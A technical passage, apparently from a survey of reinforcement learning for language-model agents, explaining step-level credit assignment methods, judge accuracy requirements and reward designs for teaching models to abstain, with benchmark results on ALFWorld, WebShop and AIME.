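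The labels affect training in three ways. First, a successful attempt loses reward in proportion to its share of redundant steps. If the penalty coefficient is 0.2 and a quarter of the steps are redundant, the reward falls from 1 to 0.95. Second, necessary steps receive a bonus, as do the steps before the first error in a failed attempt. Third, the program deletes redundant steps from old attempts, executes the shortened versions and adds them to the training data. These can give the agent examples of efficient solutions that it would rarely produce by itself.

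### Comparing steps across existing attempts

GRPO already makes several attempts at each task, and these sometimes reach the same situation. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this overlap to estimate credit without additional attempts. For each step, the method finds steps in other attempts at the same task where the agent saw the same thing, and averages their returns, giving more weight to steps with a similar history. The step's credit is its own return minus this average, plus an estimate of how much the agent's prospects improved over the next two steps.

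The method reached success rates of 96.9% on ALFWorld and 75.0% on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 97.4% and 79.4% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Ignoring differences in history lowered the smaller model's success rate by 3.7 percentage points on ALFWorld and 2.6 on WebShop. Comparing each step with steps from its own attempt, in addition to those from other attempts, lowered it by 6.3 and 19.0 points. A likely reason is that the average the program subtracts from an attempt's outcome then includes that same outcome.

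With the smaller model, the gain over GRPO was up to 21.6 points on ALFWorld and 18.5 on WebShop. The WebShop gain implies a success rate of about 56.5% for GRPO, compared with 71.4% in the table above, so part of the apparent benefit depends on how well the baseline performed. ALFWorld is also becoming too easy to separate the best methods. In the same study, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 96.4% of ALFWorld tasks without training on them.

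These comparisons depend on the same observation appearing in more than one attempt. Such repeats are common in a simulated kitchen with a limited number of rooms and objects, but rare in free-form writing. If no other attempt contains the same observation, the program compares the step with all steps from other attempts at the task, which is a much rougher standard.

### How accurate a step label has to be

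The five-step example shows when imperfect step labels are useful. Suppose a judge marks each step +1 or −1 and makes errors at random. If the judge is right 70% of the time, its labels produce the same average update as the reward of the whole attempt, with the same amount of noise. If the task has ten steps and the policy still gets each right with probability 0.8, 57% accuracy is enough. When more steps can ruin the attempt, the outcome gives less information about any one of them, but the judge's accuracy need not change.

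Systematic errors are more harmful than random ones. If the judge always approves a particular wrong action, such as a search that looks thorough but finds nothing, more data strengthens the mistake. Whole-attempt rewards avoid this problem when they measure the real goal, because their errors about single steps average out over fresh attempts. They also require a program to make only one check, at the end of the attempt. Replacing one weight per segment with separate step weights lowered success in the robot experiments of Taranovic and colleagues, but adding comparisons between steps raised it for the language agents of Truong and colleagues.

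Outcome rewards can also teach a model to make a decision partway through an attempt. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained models to recognise when they should give up. The reward was 1 for a success, 0 for an error, and a value c in between for a safe alternative, such as answering "I don't know". The models had no labels showing which problems were too hard or when to stop. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points.

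Simply maximising the average of these rewards was unreliable. In a maze where the agent could reach either a difficult goal or an easy safe square, every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards led the policy to choose the safe square every time. Once one outcome is nearly certain, the gradient almost vanishes, just as it did in the five-step example when successes were rare. Arora, Liu and colleagues therefore maximise

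(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

The logarithms give rare good outcomes more weight. Suppose eight attempts consist of one success, two safe alternatives and five errors, and c = 0.8. Ignoring a small smoothing constant, the success scores 0.2/1 + 0.8/3 = 0.467, each safe alternative scores 0.8/3 = 0.267 and each error scores 0. Subtracting the average of 0.125 gives weights of +0.342, +0.142 and −0.125. Every step in an attempt still has the same weight, so the improvement comes from changing the score of the whole attempt and requires no step labels.
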